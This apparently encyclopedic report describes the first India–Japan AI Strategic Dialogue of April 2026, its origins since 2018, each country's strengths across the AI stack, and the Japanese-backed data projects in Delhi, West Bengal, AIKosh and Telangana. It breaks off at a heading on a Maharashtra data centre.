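# The first India–Japan AI Strategic Dialogue, April 2026

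## What was held, and where India and Japan stand in AI

The India–Japan AI Strategic Dialogue (the Dialogue) is a series of talks on artificial intelligence between the foreign ministries of India and Japan. It is meant to carry out the Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative (JAI), which the two prime ministers launched in August 2025. Officials held the first round in Mumbai on 21 April 2026, and AI companies from both countries met in Bengaluru the next day. Takahiro Hanada of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MOFA) and Amit A. Shukla of India's Ministry of External Affairs (MEA) chaired the talks. The talks covered foreign policy on AI, joint projects, the movement of skilled workers and AI governance, according to MOFA's published summary, *1st Japan-India AI Strategic Dialogue* (2026). They produced no treaty. The two sides agreed to keep talking and to hold the next round in Japan,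 but did not name a date, as ThePrint's *First India-Japan AI Strategic Dialogue held; both sides seek avenues of cooperation* (2026) reported from an MEA statement.

### What a strategic dialogue is

The term "strategic dialogue" has no fixed legal meaning. Foreign ministries use it for recurring talks, held at very different ranks, about a whole relationship or subject rather than a single deal or dispute. The Indian and Japanese foreign ministers held the 19th round of their own strategic dialogue in Tokyo in November 2026, according to The Sentinel's *EAM S Jaishankar holds strategic dialogue with Japan in Tokyo* (2026). That same week they met with the defence ministers in a format called "2+2", and AI came up there too, according to Hindustan Times' *India-Japan 2+2 dialogue* (2026). Below the ministers, the top career diplomats of the two foreign ministries lead a separate dialogue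 on economic security, which means protecting a country from pressure or disruption through its supplies, technology and trade.

The AI talks are held at a lower level still. Shukla is a Joint Secretary who heads two divisions, one for cyber diplomacy and one for e-governance and information technology. The *Organization Structure* of India's Ministry of External Affairs places both divisions under an Additional Secretary, who works under the Foreign Secretary. Hanada's title, Deputy Assistant Minister, is a civil service rank, not a political one. A biography of an earlier holder of that rank, *Mr. YAMANAKA Osamu*, published by APRSAF, a forum of Asia-Pacific space agencies, equates it with Deputy Director-General, roughly a deputy to the head of a bureau. MOFA places Hanada in its Economic Bureau, while MEA calls him Deputy Assistant Minister for Cyber Security. He may well hold both posts,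 and the rank is the same either way.

*Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative*, a January 2026 outline from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, sets the Dialogue two tasks: to make existing projects visible and to identify priorities for the future, in the hope that action follows. Officials at this level can compare their lists of projects and priorities, identify gaps, take proposals home and set the next agenda. They can't spend other ministries' money, change a law or oblige a company to invest. The Dialogue runs none of the projects in the outline, which names a ministry or agency for each one, such as Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) for work on language models and the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA) for several data platforms.

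Chips illustrate this limit, because they are mainly discussed in a separate set of talks between more senior people. The economic security dialogue that met in New Delhi on 11 May 2026 concentrated on semiconductors and critical minerals, as Adnkronos' *Japan, India Agree to Further Economic Security Ties* (2026) reported from the Japanese news agency Jiji. The economist Manish Sharma, in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Japan-India Cooperation Takes Off*, counted the Mumbai meeting among several promising starts that spring, but cautioned that these were only first meetings and that the AI talks still needed to produce joint research projects.

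### The AI stack, layer by layer

MEA said the Mumbai talks covered "the entire AI stack", meaning the layers that an AI service depends on. Suppose a farmer asks a phone app, in Marathi, what is wrong with a crop. The app is the top layer. It passes the question to a model, which developers trained on a large body of data. The model runs in a data centre on specialised chips, which factories make with machines and materials that only a few companies sell. India and Japan are each strong at some layers and dependent on other countries at others.

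Neither country makes the leading AI chips, which are mostly graphics processors (GPUs) that carry out many simple calculations at once. Japan's strength is in the equipment and materials that chip factories buy. Kurihara and Kaur (2026), in *Indo–Japanese Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief for the Indian think tank CSEP, name Tokyo Electron, which makes fabrication equipment; Disco, which makes the saws and grinders that cut and thin silicon wafers; and Sumco, which makes the wafers. A newer Japanese company, Rapidus, is developing very advanced 2-nanometre-class AI chips.

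India is much further behind in chipmaking. Tata Electronics and Taiwan's Powerchip are investing $9.6 billion in the country's first chip fabrication plant, at Dholera in Gujarat. Kurihara and Kaur expected production to begin by the end of 2026, but in May the Institute of Geoeconomics gave the date as 2028. The planned output is mainly everyday chips, such as power controllers, display drivers and microcontrollers, with some logic chips for high-performance computing.

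Computing power is where India's government has put its effort. The IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of ₹10,372 crore. A crore is ten million, so that is about 104 billion rupees, or roughly US$1.1 billion at the exchange rate of late April 2026. The Mission has seven parts:

- computing capacity
- data-sharing infrastructure
- foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt)
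- applications
- training of people
- support for start-ups
- safe and trusted AI

Making chips is not among them. The Mission mostly doesn't buy chips either. Private companies supply the GPUs, and the government subsidises the researchers and start-ups that use them. By August 2026 it had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and sanctioned 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). This equals about 1,060 GPUs running non-stop for a year, or four to five per project, which is decent for a university group but far too little to train a leading model. The total stock of GPUs is larger. In January 2025 the IT minister announced a facility of 18,693, and the government counts its support for home-grown foundation models separately from the 237 projects.

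Japan's best-known public machine for AI is the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), which a national research institute developed and which Kurihara and Kaur rank among the world's most powerful public-sector supercomputers. They describe it as exascale, meaning it can do at least a billion billion calculations a second, or 1,000 petaflops. India's National Supercomputing Mission had 40 machines with a combined 68 petaflops in September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). These speeds aren't directly comparable, because operators of AI machines usually quote speeds for low-precision arithmetic, while operators of scientific machines quote them for high-precision arithmetic, which is far slower. The IndiaAI Mission has ordered an AI system of 1.1 exaflops, which on paper is sixteen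 times as fast as those 40 machines combined. Japan is probably ahead in public computing, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

Good numbers on data are harder to find. India's government says the country accounts for nearly 20 per cent of the world's data, but much of what phones and payment systems generate never becomes usable for training models. Japan's role at this layer is largely to help India, since MOFA lists several Indian data-sharing platforms among the projects it supports.

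Both countries build AI models. The IndiaAI Mission has selected 20 proposals, 12 for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight for small language models. Japan's developers include the company Preferred Networks and the National Institute of Informatics. The two governments' shared ambitions for models are fairly narrow. Their prime ministers issued a joint statement on AI in July 2026, and the Japanese-language summary from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *AI協力に関する日印共同声明（概要）* (2026), describes cooperation on multilingual models and on models for particular fields. These documents contain no proposal for a joint rival to the strongest general models.

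India's programme had led to 62 prototypes and 20 working applications by August 2026, according to ANI. Japan's advantage is in machines that act in the physical world. Kurihara and Kaur name FANUC, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and Honda as the robotics companies India should look to.

India, however, is ahead of Japan in skilled workers. The usual figure for India is more than 420,000 workers in AI-related roles. Kurihara and Kaur took it from material dated between 2020 and 2025, and "AI-related" is a broad category that may count someone who connects a chatbot to a company's website the same as someone who trains models. India also has the second-largest group of contributors to AI projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Japan has too few engineers, and in 2019 METI projected a shortfall of up to 790,000 IT workers by 2030. That estimate predates AI systems that write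 software, so it is a weak guide to the actual shortfall in 2030. The shortage is still a concern, though, and MOFA gives India's "abundant human resources" as one of the reasons for cooperating.

Japan's nearest equivalent to the IndiaAI Mission is the AI Basic Plan, which its cabinet adopted in December 2025. The Plan is more a set of instructions to the whole government than a single fund. Its stated aim is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and it calls for faster adoption in offices, factories and public services as well as stronger domestic development. It favours AI for robots and science, where Japanese industry and laboratories already have a base to build on. India's programme responds to a shortage of computing power, while Japan's responds to slow adoption and a weak domestic software industry. That difference is a large part of why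 officials on both sides think they have something to offer each other.

### Between American and Chinese models

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, are mostly Chinese. Relying on either group carries risks for the Indian and Japanese governments. An American company can change its prices or terms, and the US government can restrict what it sells abroad. A Chinese developer can't switch off a model that runs on a local server, but it can decide not to release the next version, and both India and Japan have security disputes with China.

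The Week (2026) reported that when the two countries launched JAI in August 2025, Japan said it wanted to rely less on American and Chinese AI. MOFA's January outline is more guarded. It refers to economic security and to "autonomy and competitiveness", does not single out either country as a source of risk, and lists a joint research programme with the United States and Australia among the projects. India's reasons are clearer. Kurihara and Kaur argue that the Trump administration's tariffs showed the danger of depending on one partner, and the Institute of Geoeconomics noted that an 18 per cent American tariff on Indian goods was still in force in the spring of 2026. Yet India also has a technology agreement with Washington, called TRUST, which covers AI and chips. Both governments are adding a partner, and neither shows any sign of dropping the United States.

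### Do Indian talent and Japanese hardware fit together?

*India, Japan launch inaugural AI dialogue to shape next decade*, an ANI news agency report carried by The Tribune, makes the popular case for the partnership, describing its aim as joining India's "massive talent pool" to Japan's "hardware precision". Kurihara and Kaur argue in more detail that India wants to expand its computing power but lacks chip-making equipment, AI-grade computers and robotics. Japan has all of these, they say, and buying from Japan makes India less exposed to the United States. Their argument is worth checking against cases, since Kurihara works for the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state lender that finances Japanese business abroad, and an institutional interest may lie behind the enthusiasm.

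Some of them support it. In 2021 India's Qure.ai and Japan's Fujifilm put Qure.ai's software on a portable Fujifilm X-ray machine. The software reads chest images on the spot for signs of tuberculosis and other lung disease, without an internet connection, so the machine can be used in villages that have no radiologist. This fits the slogan exactly, and it came four years before JAI. In 2024 Tokyo Electron signed a memorandum with Tata Electronics to equip Tata's chip plants. Japanese companies such as Daikin, Mitsubishi Electric and Fuji Electric also sell the cooling and power equipment that every large data centre needs, whoever made its chips.

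The word "hardware" is ambiguous here because it covers both chips and the machines that make them. Japan sells plenty of the machines but no leading AI chips. Companies supplying GPUs to the IndiaAI Mission get them from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon's cloud arm AWS and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), and all five are American. Japan relies on American chips too, and ABCI runs on Nvidia processors. In April 2025, NTT DATA of Japan, the Indian cloud company Neysa and the state of Telangana agreed to build a data-centre cluster in Hyderabad with room for up to 25,000 GPUs. A Japanese company would lead the construction, but the chips would almost certainly be American. Rapidus could change this if it succeeds, but its business is making chips to other companies' designs, so someone would still have to design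 a competitive AI chip.

Both countries also lack a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, and their partnership won't by itself produce one. Training one would take far more computing power than either government has offered its developers, and people who have trained such models before. Many of India's best engineers already have jobs in this field. Kurihara and Kaur count it as a strength of India's that Microsoft, Meta and Google use their Indian engineering centres to help train large language models. It is a strength, but it also means that a Japanese company hiring in Bengaluru is bidding against the American companies that both governments would like to depend on less.

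India and Japan therefore complement each other around the edges of the AI stack, in factory equipment, power, cooling, robots, medical devices and specialised models, but not at the two layers where they depend most on other countries. The governments seem to know this. According to MOFA's summary, the prime ministers used the July statement to launch a joint analysis of weak points across the whole stack and of openings for cooperation, a sensible step before promising to fix any of the weak points.

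## How the talks came about, 2018 to January 2026

Indian and Japanese officials had been signing documents about AI for more than seven years before they met in Mumbai. The two countries included AI in a digital partnership in 2018. Their prime ministers launched a separate AI initiative in August 2025, and their foreign ministers decided in January 2026 to hold regular talks on AI. The two digital partnership agreements were non-binding and had no dedicated funding, so they are much better evidence of what each government wanted than of what it did.

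### The Digital Partnership of 2018

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and Japan's METI signed the first agreement on 29 October 2018. MeitY's *Memorandum of Cooperation on India-Japan Digital Partnership* (2018) gives reasons close to those officials gave in 2026: AI products would increasingly need hardware and software that worked together, each country had strengths to offer, and Japanese companies should treat India as both a big market and a place to develop products for the world. A fact sheet of the same date, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *India-Japan Cooperation on Digital Partnership* (2018), already uses the slogan about Indian software and Japanese hardware, applying it to an "IT Corridor" between India's software industry association and Hiroshima prefecture.

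On AI, the two ministries promised three things. METI would sign a statement of intent with NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Hyderabad would sign a memorandum with the AI research centre of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). Japan would encourage its companies to work with the AI and data science centres that India was opening, and would also look into opening a joint one. The fact sheet records the statement of intent as signed, but lists the link between IIT Hyderabad and AIST only as a possibility to explore.

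The promises on start-ups and jobs were more specific. They included a start-up hub in Bengaluru, a competition whose five winners Japan would consider inviting to visit, and job fairs for Indian graduates. The agreement ran for three years, each side paid its own costs, and either could leave with 30 days' notice.

The public record contains little evidence that the AI part of the partnership produced results. In May 2022 a working group on information and communications technology was still stressing the need for more cooperation under the partnership, with AI in a list of emerging technologies, according to domain-b's *Japan-India joint working group on ICT calls for increased cooperation* (2022). The group's officials mainly discussed 5G, network security, submarine cables and quantum communications. MEA's August 2025 brief, *India-Japan Bilateral Relations*, credited the partnership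 with work on start-ups, exchanges of digital talent and a later expansion into semiconductors, but mentioned no result in AI. Some research may have gone ahead without appearing in such a short brief, but a large joint AI project probably would have been included.

Kurihara and Kaur similarly found that private investment and venture capital had driven most of the two countries' AI collaboration so far, and that it had mainly produced proofs of concept. They argue that this collaboration won't grow into a lasting partnership without more government involvement, especially in health care, farming and education, where companies may not see enough profit to act alone.

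### The Tokyo summit of August 2025

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, visited Tokyo on 29 and 30 August 2025 for the 15th annual summit with his Japanese counterpart, Shigeru Ishiba. Four days before he arrived, METI and MeitY replaced the 2018 agreement with a broader one, the *Memorandum of Cooperation on India-Japan Digital Partnership 2.0* (2025).

The new agreement has a separate section on AI, whereas in 2018 AI came mostly under research. The ministries said they would share knowledge about models, uses, computing resources and data rules. They would also consider a joint programme on AI security and safety, and cooperate on setting up an AI safety institute, a body that studies and tests the risks of AI systems. In the most ambitious clause, they said they would explore coordinating their policies on the AI stack of software, hardware and digital infrastructure, in view of "the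 strategic importance of AI for economic security".

Four of the six AI clauses open with "explore". The agreement lasts five years and again creates no legal obligations, and any activity depends on available funding. A new confidentiality clause covers information that the two sides exchange, so outsiders may never learn much about the work's progress. MeitY and METI coordinate the partnership through a joint working group. The agreement names several other Japanese ministries as supporters, but not MOFA.

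At the summit itself, Modi and Ishiba launched the AI Cooperation Initiative (JAI). In their *15th Japan-India Annual Summit Joint Statement* (2025) they gave it these aims:

- cooperation on AI, including large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce language
- places for companies and universities to exchange ideas
- joint research projects
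- the development and operation of data centres in India

They attached no budget, timetable or measure of success. MOFA's Japanese-language launch sheet, *日印AI協力イニシアティブ（JAI）*, adds exchanges of students and young researchers, and technical help with the AI policies of MeitY and the state of Telangana. MOFA said the aim was to find joint solutions to economic and social problems, and that India hopes to take solutions that work at home to other developing countries.

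Several news reports in April 2026 named the wrong Japanese prime minister. A story from the news agency ANI, carried by LatestLY, said Modi and Fumio Kishida established the initiative at a 2025 summit. *Japan-India Summit Meeting and Working Dinner (Summary)* (2025), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, confirms that Ishiba was the host. Ishiba had already met Modi as prime minister in October 2024. The mistake probably began at ANI, because the MEA press release it quotes refers only to "the Prime Ministers of India and Japan". Kishida held a summit with Modi in 2022, which may explain the error.

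MEA also called AI cooperation "a central pillar" of the *Japan-India Joint Vision for the Next Decade*, which the two leaders adopted at the Tokyo summit, but this overstates its place in the document. The Joint Vision has eight headings, from the economy to ties between Indian states and Japanese prefectures. JAI is one of seven items under the second heading, economic security, and AI appears in a few other places, such as railway maintenance and a fund for start-ups.

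Officials don't seem to have settled on how to classify AI. The joint statement places it beside the digital partnership, the Japanese prime minister's office put it under economy, investment and innovation, and the Indian government's *Fact Sheet* on economic security cooperation lists it under science. The choice matters a little because economic security is about dependence on other countries, while the other headings are about growth or research.

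Modi and Ishiba also launched an Economic Security Initiative to strengthen supply chains and speed up cooperation on critical technologies. They gave priority to semiconductors, critical minerals, pharmaceuticals, clean energy and telecommunications. AI is not one of these five sectors, but MOFA's Japanese-language outline, *日印経済安全保障協力イニシアティブ* (2025), lists JAI and Digital Partnership 2.0 as related frameworks. It also lists the vice-ministerial economic security dialogue, which had started in November 2024.

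The largest figure at the summit was a target of ¥10 trillion, about $68 billion, in private Japanese investment in India. The joint statement sets no deadline, but Modi put it at ten years in remarks reported in News On AIR's *PM Modi, Japanese PM Ishiba Attend 15th India-Japan Summit in Tokyo* (2025), which would mean ¥1 trillion a year. The previous target, set in 2022, was ¥5 trillion over five years, and the Japanese prime minister's office said the money had arrived in three, or about ¥1.7 trillion a year. The new target is therefore not clearly a faster pace, though the two are hard to compare because the old one also counted public money. India's figure for Japanese direct investment is far lower than either, at $2.5 billion in the 2024–25 financial year, so the totals depend heavily on what the governments count. The leaders reserved none of the ¥10 trillion for AI, and the companies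 will decide where it goes.

### The foreign ministers' decision of January 2026

Sanae Takaichi had replaced Ishiba as prime minister by the time the two governments decided how to take the initiative forward. Her foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, visited Delhi in January 2026 for the 18th round of the foreign ministers' strategic dialogue. On 16 January Motegi and S. Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, agreed to establish the AI Dialogue "to promote concrete cooperation", according to the summary by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026). Motegi also said that Japan would invite 500 highly skilled Indian AI professionals by 2030, and offered support for the AI summit that India was to host in February.

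India described the decision in stronger terms. MEA spokesperson Randhir Jaiswal told a press conference that the ministers had "launched the AI dialogue" that day, according to NDTV's *India, Japan Launch AI Dialogue, Joint Working Group On Critical Minerals*. The Japanese wording is more accurate, since the first round was still three months away. The Japanese summary doesn't specify who would lead the talks or when they would begin. The same meeting produced firmer dates for talks on economic security. The ministers wanted companies from the two countries to start a dialogue on it by the end of March, and India expected the next vice-ministerial round in the first half of the year.

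By the prime ministers' count in August 2025, India and Japan had more than seventy dialogues and working groups, and MeitY and METI had just renewed theirs. But the two countries seem to have lacked a forum for discussing AI as a whole. On the Japanese side alone, several ministries and agencies shared out JAI's projects, with the education and science ministry taking the research exchanges and the communications ministry the data centres. The Japanese news agency Jiji, in Adnkronos' *Japan, India to Boost Collaboration in Economic Security, AI* (2026), described the planned talks as bringing together the relevant government officials. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan likewise wanted "broad participation" from ministries and agencies. The first round took place nearly eight months after the initiative was launched.

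### Why the two governments wanted the talks

The two governments' official explanations are general. MOFA's January 2026 outline put business alongside autonomy and economic security. The ministry wanted Japanese companies to expand in India's growing markets and Japan's economy to benefit from India's growth. The Indian fact sheet of August 2025 refers to "security challenges emanating from certain economic inter-linkages", meaning dependence on a country that might exploit it. Neither government says in the joint statement, the Joint Vision or the fact sheet that it wants to depend less on American or Chinese AI.

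That explanation comes from the press. Two days before the Tokyo summit, the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the plan for JAI from unnamed government sources and placed it in the context of the race between the United States, China and others. Asia News Network republished the story as *Japan, India plan to establish AI cooperation framework* (2025). The Week attributed the concern to Japan but did not identify who had stated it. In July 2026 the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported more directly that Japan was setting up AI dialogues with a range of countries to rely less on the top American and Chinese firms and to promote its own companies abroad. The South China Morning Post carried that story as *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026). India was one of several partners; Japan had, for example, held its first high-level AI talks with France in June.

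The claim is believable, given MOFA's language about autonomy. Kyodo cited the US government's decision to restrict access to Fable and Mythos, models made by the American company Anthropic, as a sign of the risk in relying on foreign AI. The decision gives Japan a good reason to continue the talks with India, but it can't be why Ishiba launched the initiative in August 2025, because the models came out later.

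India's quarrel with Washington better fits the timing of the summit. The Wire reported that Modi arrived in Tokyo while India was dealing with steep American tariffs. President Donald Trump had also called India a "dead economy" that summer, a remark that The Diplomat's *Japan Signals Confidence in Indian Economy During PM Modi's Visit to Tokyo* (2025) contrasted with Japan's investment pledge. The Nation Thailand's *Japanese, Indian leaders agree to boost security, economic ties* (2025) linked the summit's economic agreements to uncertainty over American tariffs. Visitors from an American think tank wrote in *The U.S.–India AI Moment*, on the Substack newsletter scsp222, that the first message they heard in New Delhi was that "a degree of trust had been broken".

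Kurihara and Kaur base their case for Japan partly on this distrust. They also argue that the American AI industry depends on Chinese hardware and imports, so a break in that supply could affect India through its American partners. A stronger Japanese connection in computing hardware would reduce the harm.

These interpretations come from journalists and analysts. India did not cite the tariffs as a reason in its joint documents with Japan. The tariffs may well explain why the cooperation became more urgent in 2025, but they can't explain how it began, because MeitY and METI had agreed to work together on AI in 2018. At their January meeting, however, Motegi and Jaishankar stressed the need to keep the United States engaged in the Indo-Pacific (The Wire, 2026).

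China's restrictions on exports to Japan were a third pressure, though mainly on minerals. Around the time of the January meeting, RNA Media, an Indian outlet, mentioned unidentified reports that Beijing had banned exports to Japan of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. Motegi and Jaishankar agreed to convene a working group on minerals, and MOFA recorded their shared concern over "coercive measures in the region". They did not name China in that passage, and the phrase could cover military pressure as well as trade. In July 2026 Takaichi, speaking in New Delhi, complained of the "weaponisation of the economy", according to The Jordan Times' *India, Japan vow closer work on critical minerals*. China had announced new export controls against Japan that same week. All this made economic security more pressing for the two governments, which had already put AI cooperation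 under that heading. There is no sign that the mineral restrictions led directly to the AI talks.

Japan also planned to urge India to cooperate with the Hiroshima AI Process, according to the Yomiuri's sources. The G7 group of rich democracies began the process in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship, and it produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. India is not a G7 member, so its support would make the process look less exclusive to rich countries. METI and MeitY had already promised that week to keep working together in the Friends Group, the wider group of countries that support the process.

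## The joint projects Japan listed in January 2026

In its two-page outline of JAI from January 2026, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs grouped the work into four areas and listed a Japanese ministry or agency beside each entry, but gave no budgets or deadlines.

| Area | Entry | Japanese body | On the August 2025 launch sheet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-creation of AI solutions | Data-sharing platform for urban transport (Delhi and elsewhere) | MOFA, JICA | No |
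| | Data-sharing platform for forestry (West Bengal and elsewhere) | MOFA, JICA | No |
| Institutions and governance | Global Partnership on AI | Communications ministry | Yes |
| | International AI rules, including the Hiroshima AI Process | Communications ministry, MOFA, Cabinet Secretariat | Yes |
| Human resources | Research exchanges and joint research | Education and science ministry, Japan Science and Technology Agency | Yes, with some different programmes |
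| Infrastructure | Data centres in Maharashtra | Communications ministry, Japan ICT Fund | Yes, without naming the state |
| | Cooperation on LLMs | METI | Yes |
| | AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's data platform | MOFA, JICA | Yes, without the name |
| | Telangana's data exchange (TGDeX) and start-up challenge | MOFA, JICA | Yes, without the challenge |

The last area oddly puts language models and a start-up contest under the same heading as a data centre. This may be because the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan uses the word *kiban* in the Japanese version, which can mean a foundation or a platform as well as infrastructure.

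Six of the entries concern industry or infrastructure, and Japan had started on five of them, at least in part, before Modi and Ishiba launched JAI in August 2025. The exception is METI's work on LLMs, for which neither government has publicised an earlier project. JICA's work in transport and forestry goes back to 2023 or 2024, although MOFA left the platforms in both fields off its August 2025 launch sheet.

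MOFA was open about this, since one of the Dialogue's two tasks was to make existing projects visible. It still complicates any claim of success. The two prime ministers "acknowledged the progress" under JAI in their July 2026 joint statement, but much of what Japan had helped to build in India by then predated JAI.

### Delhi: from bus data to an AI service

The Delhi Transport Stack is a shared system for exchanging data on Delhi's buses, metro and rapid trains. A commuter may use all three in one trip, but a different operator keeps the data on each. Delhi's transport department is building the system with DXLab, JICA's unit for digital projects. JICA calls it "digital public infrastructure", the usual Indian term for a shared technical system on which others can build their own services. According to JICA's *Delhi Transport Stack*, the plan for the first phase was to combine more than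 20 datasets from six operators.

The first step is to pool the data. JICA's 2025 tender for a sister system in Mumbai describes the design, which follows Delhi's. One software layer connects to the operators' systems, a second stores their data and any files staff upload by hand, and a third provides finished services for app developers to use. The data also needs a common format. Delhi's buses use the General Transit Feed Specification (GTFS), a set of files listing routes, stops and times, with a live version that reports each vehicle's location. The Indian company Chartr supplies both, and the live feed covers more than 3,500 buses, according to Chartr's *Delhi Transport Stack*.

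Pooled data can still be inaccurate. The Delhi government's *General Transit Feed Specification* page warns that the arrival and departure times in the bus timetable are rough estimates that assume every bus travels at a constant speed. An AI model trained only on those files would learn nothing about traffic. Predicting delays requires the buses' live positions, preferably recorded over several months.

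Next, someone has to clear the data for use. Anyone can download the timetable files. The Delhi government's site gives live bus positions only to authorised users, who get a private key, although Chartr describes its live feed on the Transport Stack as open. Chartr's journey planner, which other apps can use, requires approval. Video of drivers or passengers is far more sensitive than the position of a bus, and JICA's announcements don't explain who may use it or how.

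The third step is to turn the data into a service. In November 2024 JICA and a foundation at IIT Delhi opened a competition for start-ups and researchers, with workshops and mentoring from people in the transport industry. By then the platform had more than ten partner agencies, according to JICA (2024). The organisers received over 300 entries, heard pitches from ten teams and chose five winners in February 2025:

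- Bravecore, for video surveillance to make travel safer
- Carnot Research, for an assistant that talks to passengers in several languages
- Nuverse, for video monitoring of drivers' health
- Papli Labs, for digital copies of roads made from dashcam footage
- Transit Intelligence, for AI planning of public transport operations

A planning system of the kind Transit Intelligence proposed would typically compare buses' live positions with the timetable, find where they regularly run late, and suggest new timings or routes for the operator's staff to accept or reject. JICA (2025) quoted the head of the Delhi Transport Corporation, the main bus operator, as saying that operators often struggle to get the detailed information they need to make rational decisions.

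The winners shared $100,000 and got a place in an incubation programme at IIT Delhi. The average award of $20,000 is enough for a small trial, but not to run software across a large bus fleet. In September 2026, nineteen months after the awards, the Delhi Transport Corporation was inviting proposals for AI software to predict delays, plan routes and schedule crews for its roughly 6,300 buses, according to The Pioneer's *Govt plans AI upgrade for bus management system* (2026). The corporation may yet use the Transport Stack or one of the winners for this, but the tender suggests that the trials had not given it a fleet-wide system.

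The services that use little AI got further. By November 2024 the city's One Delhi app had a journey planner, integrated ticketing and a park-and-ride service that drew on the platform. JICA also links the project to bus ticketing on the Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC), an Indian network that lets many apps sell the same tickets. Orissa Diary's *Delhi CM highlights ONDC-enabled metro, bus ticketing* (2026) reported that ONDC handled more than 500,000 metro and bus journeys a day in September 2026. That figure covers four city bus operators and almost all of India's major metros, so it is a poor measure of what JICA achieved in Delhi. At a conference in Delhi in October, experts were still urging Indian transport agencies to share data instead of working in isolation, according to Hindustan Times' *Urban Adda* (2026).

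The prize money is the only sum in JICA's announcements about the Delhi platform, so the full cost is hard to judge. Slightly more is known about Mumbai, where JICA promised financial support as well as advice, and the regional development authority set aside ₹25 crore, a little under $3 million, for the 2026–27 financial year, according to Bhagwat (2026), in *MMRDA Partners With JICA To Develop Mumbai Transport Stack*.

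Bengaluru already has a first version, which JICA developed with the Centre of Data for Public Good at the Indian Institute of Science, named as technical partner in JICA's project description. In May 2026, a few weeks after the Dialogue, JICA was looking for a company to build the second phase between June 2026 and January 2027. The work includes checks of bus operators' trips against their contracts, routes for people with limited mobility, and journey planning by chatbot. JICA's consultant, the American firm BCG, would sign the contract.

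### Forests in West Bengal

The forestry platform is much harder to identify. JICA has lent money for West Bengal's forests since 2012. When it agreed to a further loan project in March 2023, JICA and the state government decided to begin with several digital pilots.

One project addressed conflict between elephants and people, which killed 77 people in the state and injured 190 in 2021–22, according to JICA. From August 2023, JICA, the state's forest department and the organisation RESOLVE tested very small cameras with AI software that recognises elephants. When one appears, the system sends its time and location to the phones of forest officers and residents, giving them a chance to respond before the animal reaches a village. JICA chose RESOLVE partly because it had a factory and consultants in India.

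The elephant trial was a useful AI project, but it was an alarm system rather than a data-sharing platform. A data-sharing platform would combine records, such as those on tree cover, plantations, fires and wildlife, for different offices and companies to use. JICA's list of DXLab projects in the May 2026 Bengaluru tender includes the elephant trial but no forestry data platform in West Bengal, so the platform was probably still at an early stage.

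Rajasthan has the closest working model, and may well be covered by the "etc" that follows West Bengal in MOFA's list. JICA and the state's forest department first combined a forest monitoring tool and a planning tool in a system called DigiVan, then used the lessons to design a wider data exchange, according to JICA. The Hans India reported in *JICA and BCG Build India’s First Digital Public Infrastructure for Forests* that the exchange offers more than 50 datasets and that over 200 officers have been trained on the platform. If West Bengal follows the same path, it will need to agree on formats and owners for its data before it can do much with AI.

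### AIKosh and TGDeX

AIKosh is a national library of data for people building AI. MeitY launched it on 6 March 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a date confirmed by a government answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament. It opened with 316 datasets, many of them for translating between Indian languages, according to Entrepreneur India's *Government Launches AI Kosha to Strengthen AI Development*.

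Developers can search the catalogue, check each dataset's AI-readiness score, request permission where the owner requires it, and try out ideas in an online workspace. Companies and other non-government bodies can also contribute, but IndiaAI, the ministry division in charge, asks them for anonymised, non-personal data. This reduces the privacy risk, but some of the most valuable data, such as detailed medical records, will either be left out or lose some detail.

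JICA's *AI Cooperation* says the agency "contributed to the design and development" of the platform and coordinated with other donors, but it doesn't give an amount or name the parts JICA worked on. The IndiaAI Mission owns the platform, so India presumably pays most of the bill. *IndiaAI Datasets Platform (AIKosh) 2025*, by the research institute IMPRI, reports uneven standards, thin documentation and weak user support. Developers can't safely train a model on a column of numbers if they don't know what it means or how it was collected. JICA could make a modest but useful contribution by helping with standards, though MOFA's outline refers only to "technical and operational support".

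Telangana, the southern state around Hyderabad, has its own version, the Telangana Data Exchange (TGDeX). It offers start-ups and researchers datasets, subsidised GPU time, open-source models and descriptions of problems the state wants solved, according to AI Spectrum India. The Indian Institute of Science built it with strategic and technical guidance from JICA's DXLab, according to *Telangana to launch India's first state-led digital public infrastructure for AI* (2025), a report by the news agency PTI published in The Week. The institute had already worked on a separate exchange for farm data in the state.

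The state launched TGDeX on 2 July 2025, almost two months before JAI. More than 20 government departments had joined by then, and the state's IT secretary wanted all of them to contribute within months. The start-up contest on MOFA's list, the Telangana AI Rising Grand Challenge, drew over 420 proposals from 240 start-ups, and the organisers honoured its six winners at the TGDeX launch, according to News Arena India. Unless MOFA meant another round, it listed a contest that had finished six months earlier. Figures on how many people used TGDeX in 2026 are hard to find, and the number of departments alone is weak evidence of its value.

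JICA has committed far more money to Telangana's start-ups through a separate loan. In February 2024 it agreed to lend India ¥23.7 billion (about ₹1,336 crore) to support new businesses in the state, including those run by women and people in rural areas (JICA (2024)). Because the loan is for a different project and India has to repay it, it shouldn't be counted as TGDeX's budget.

### The data centre in Maharashtra

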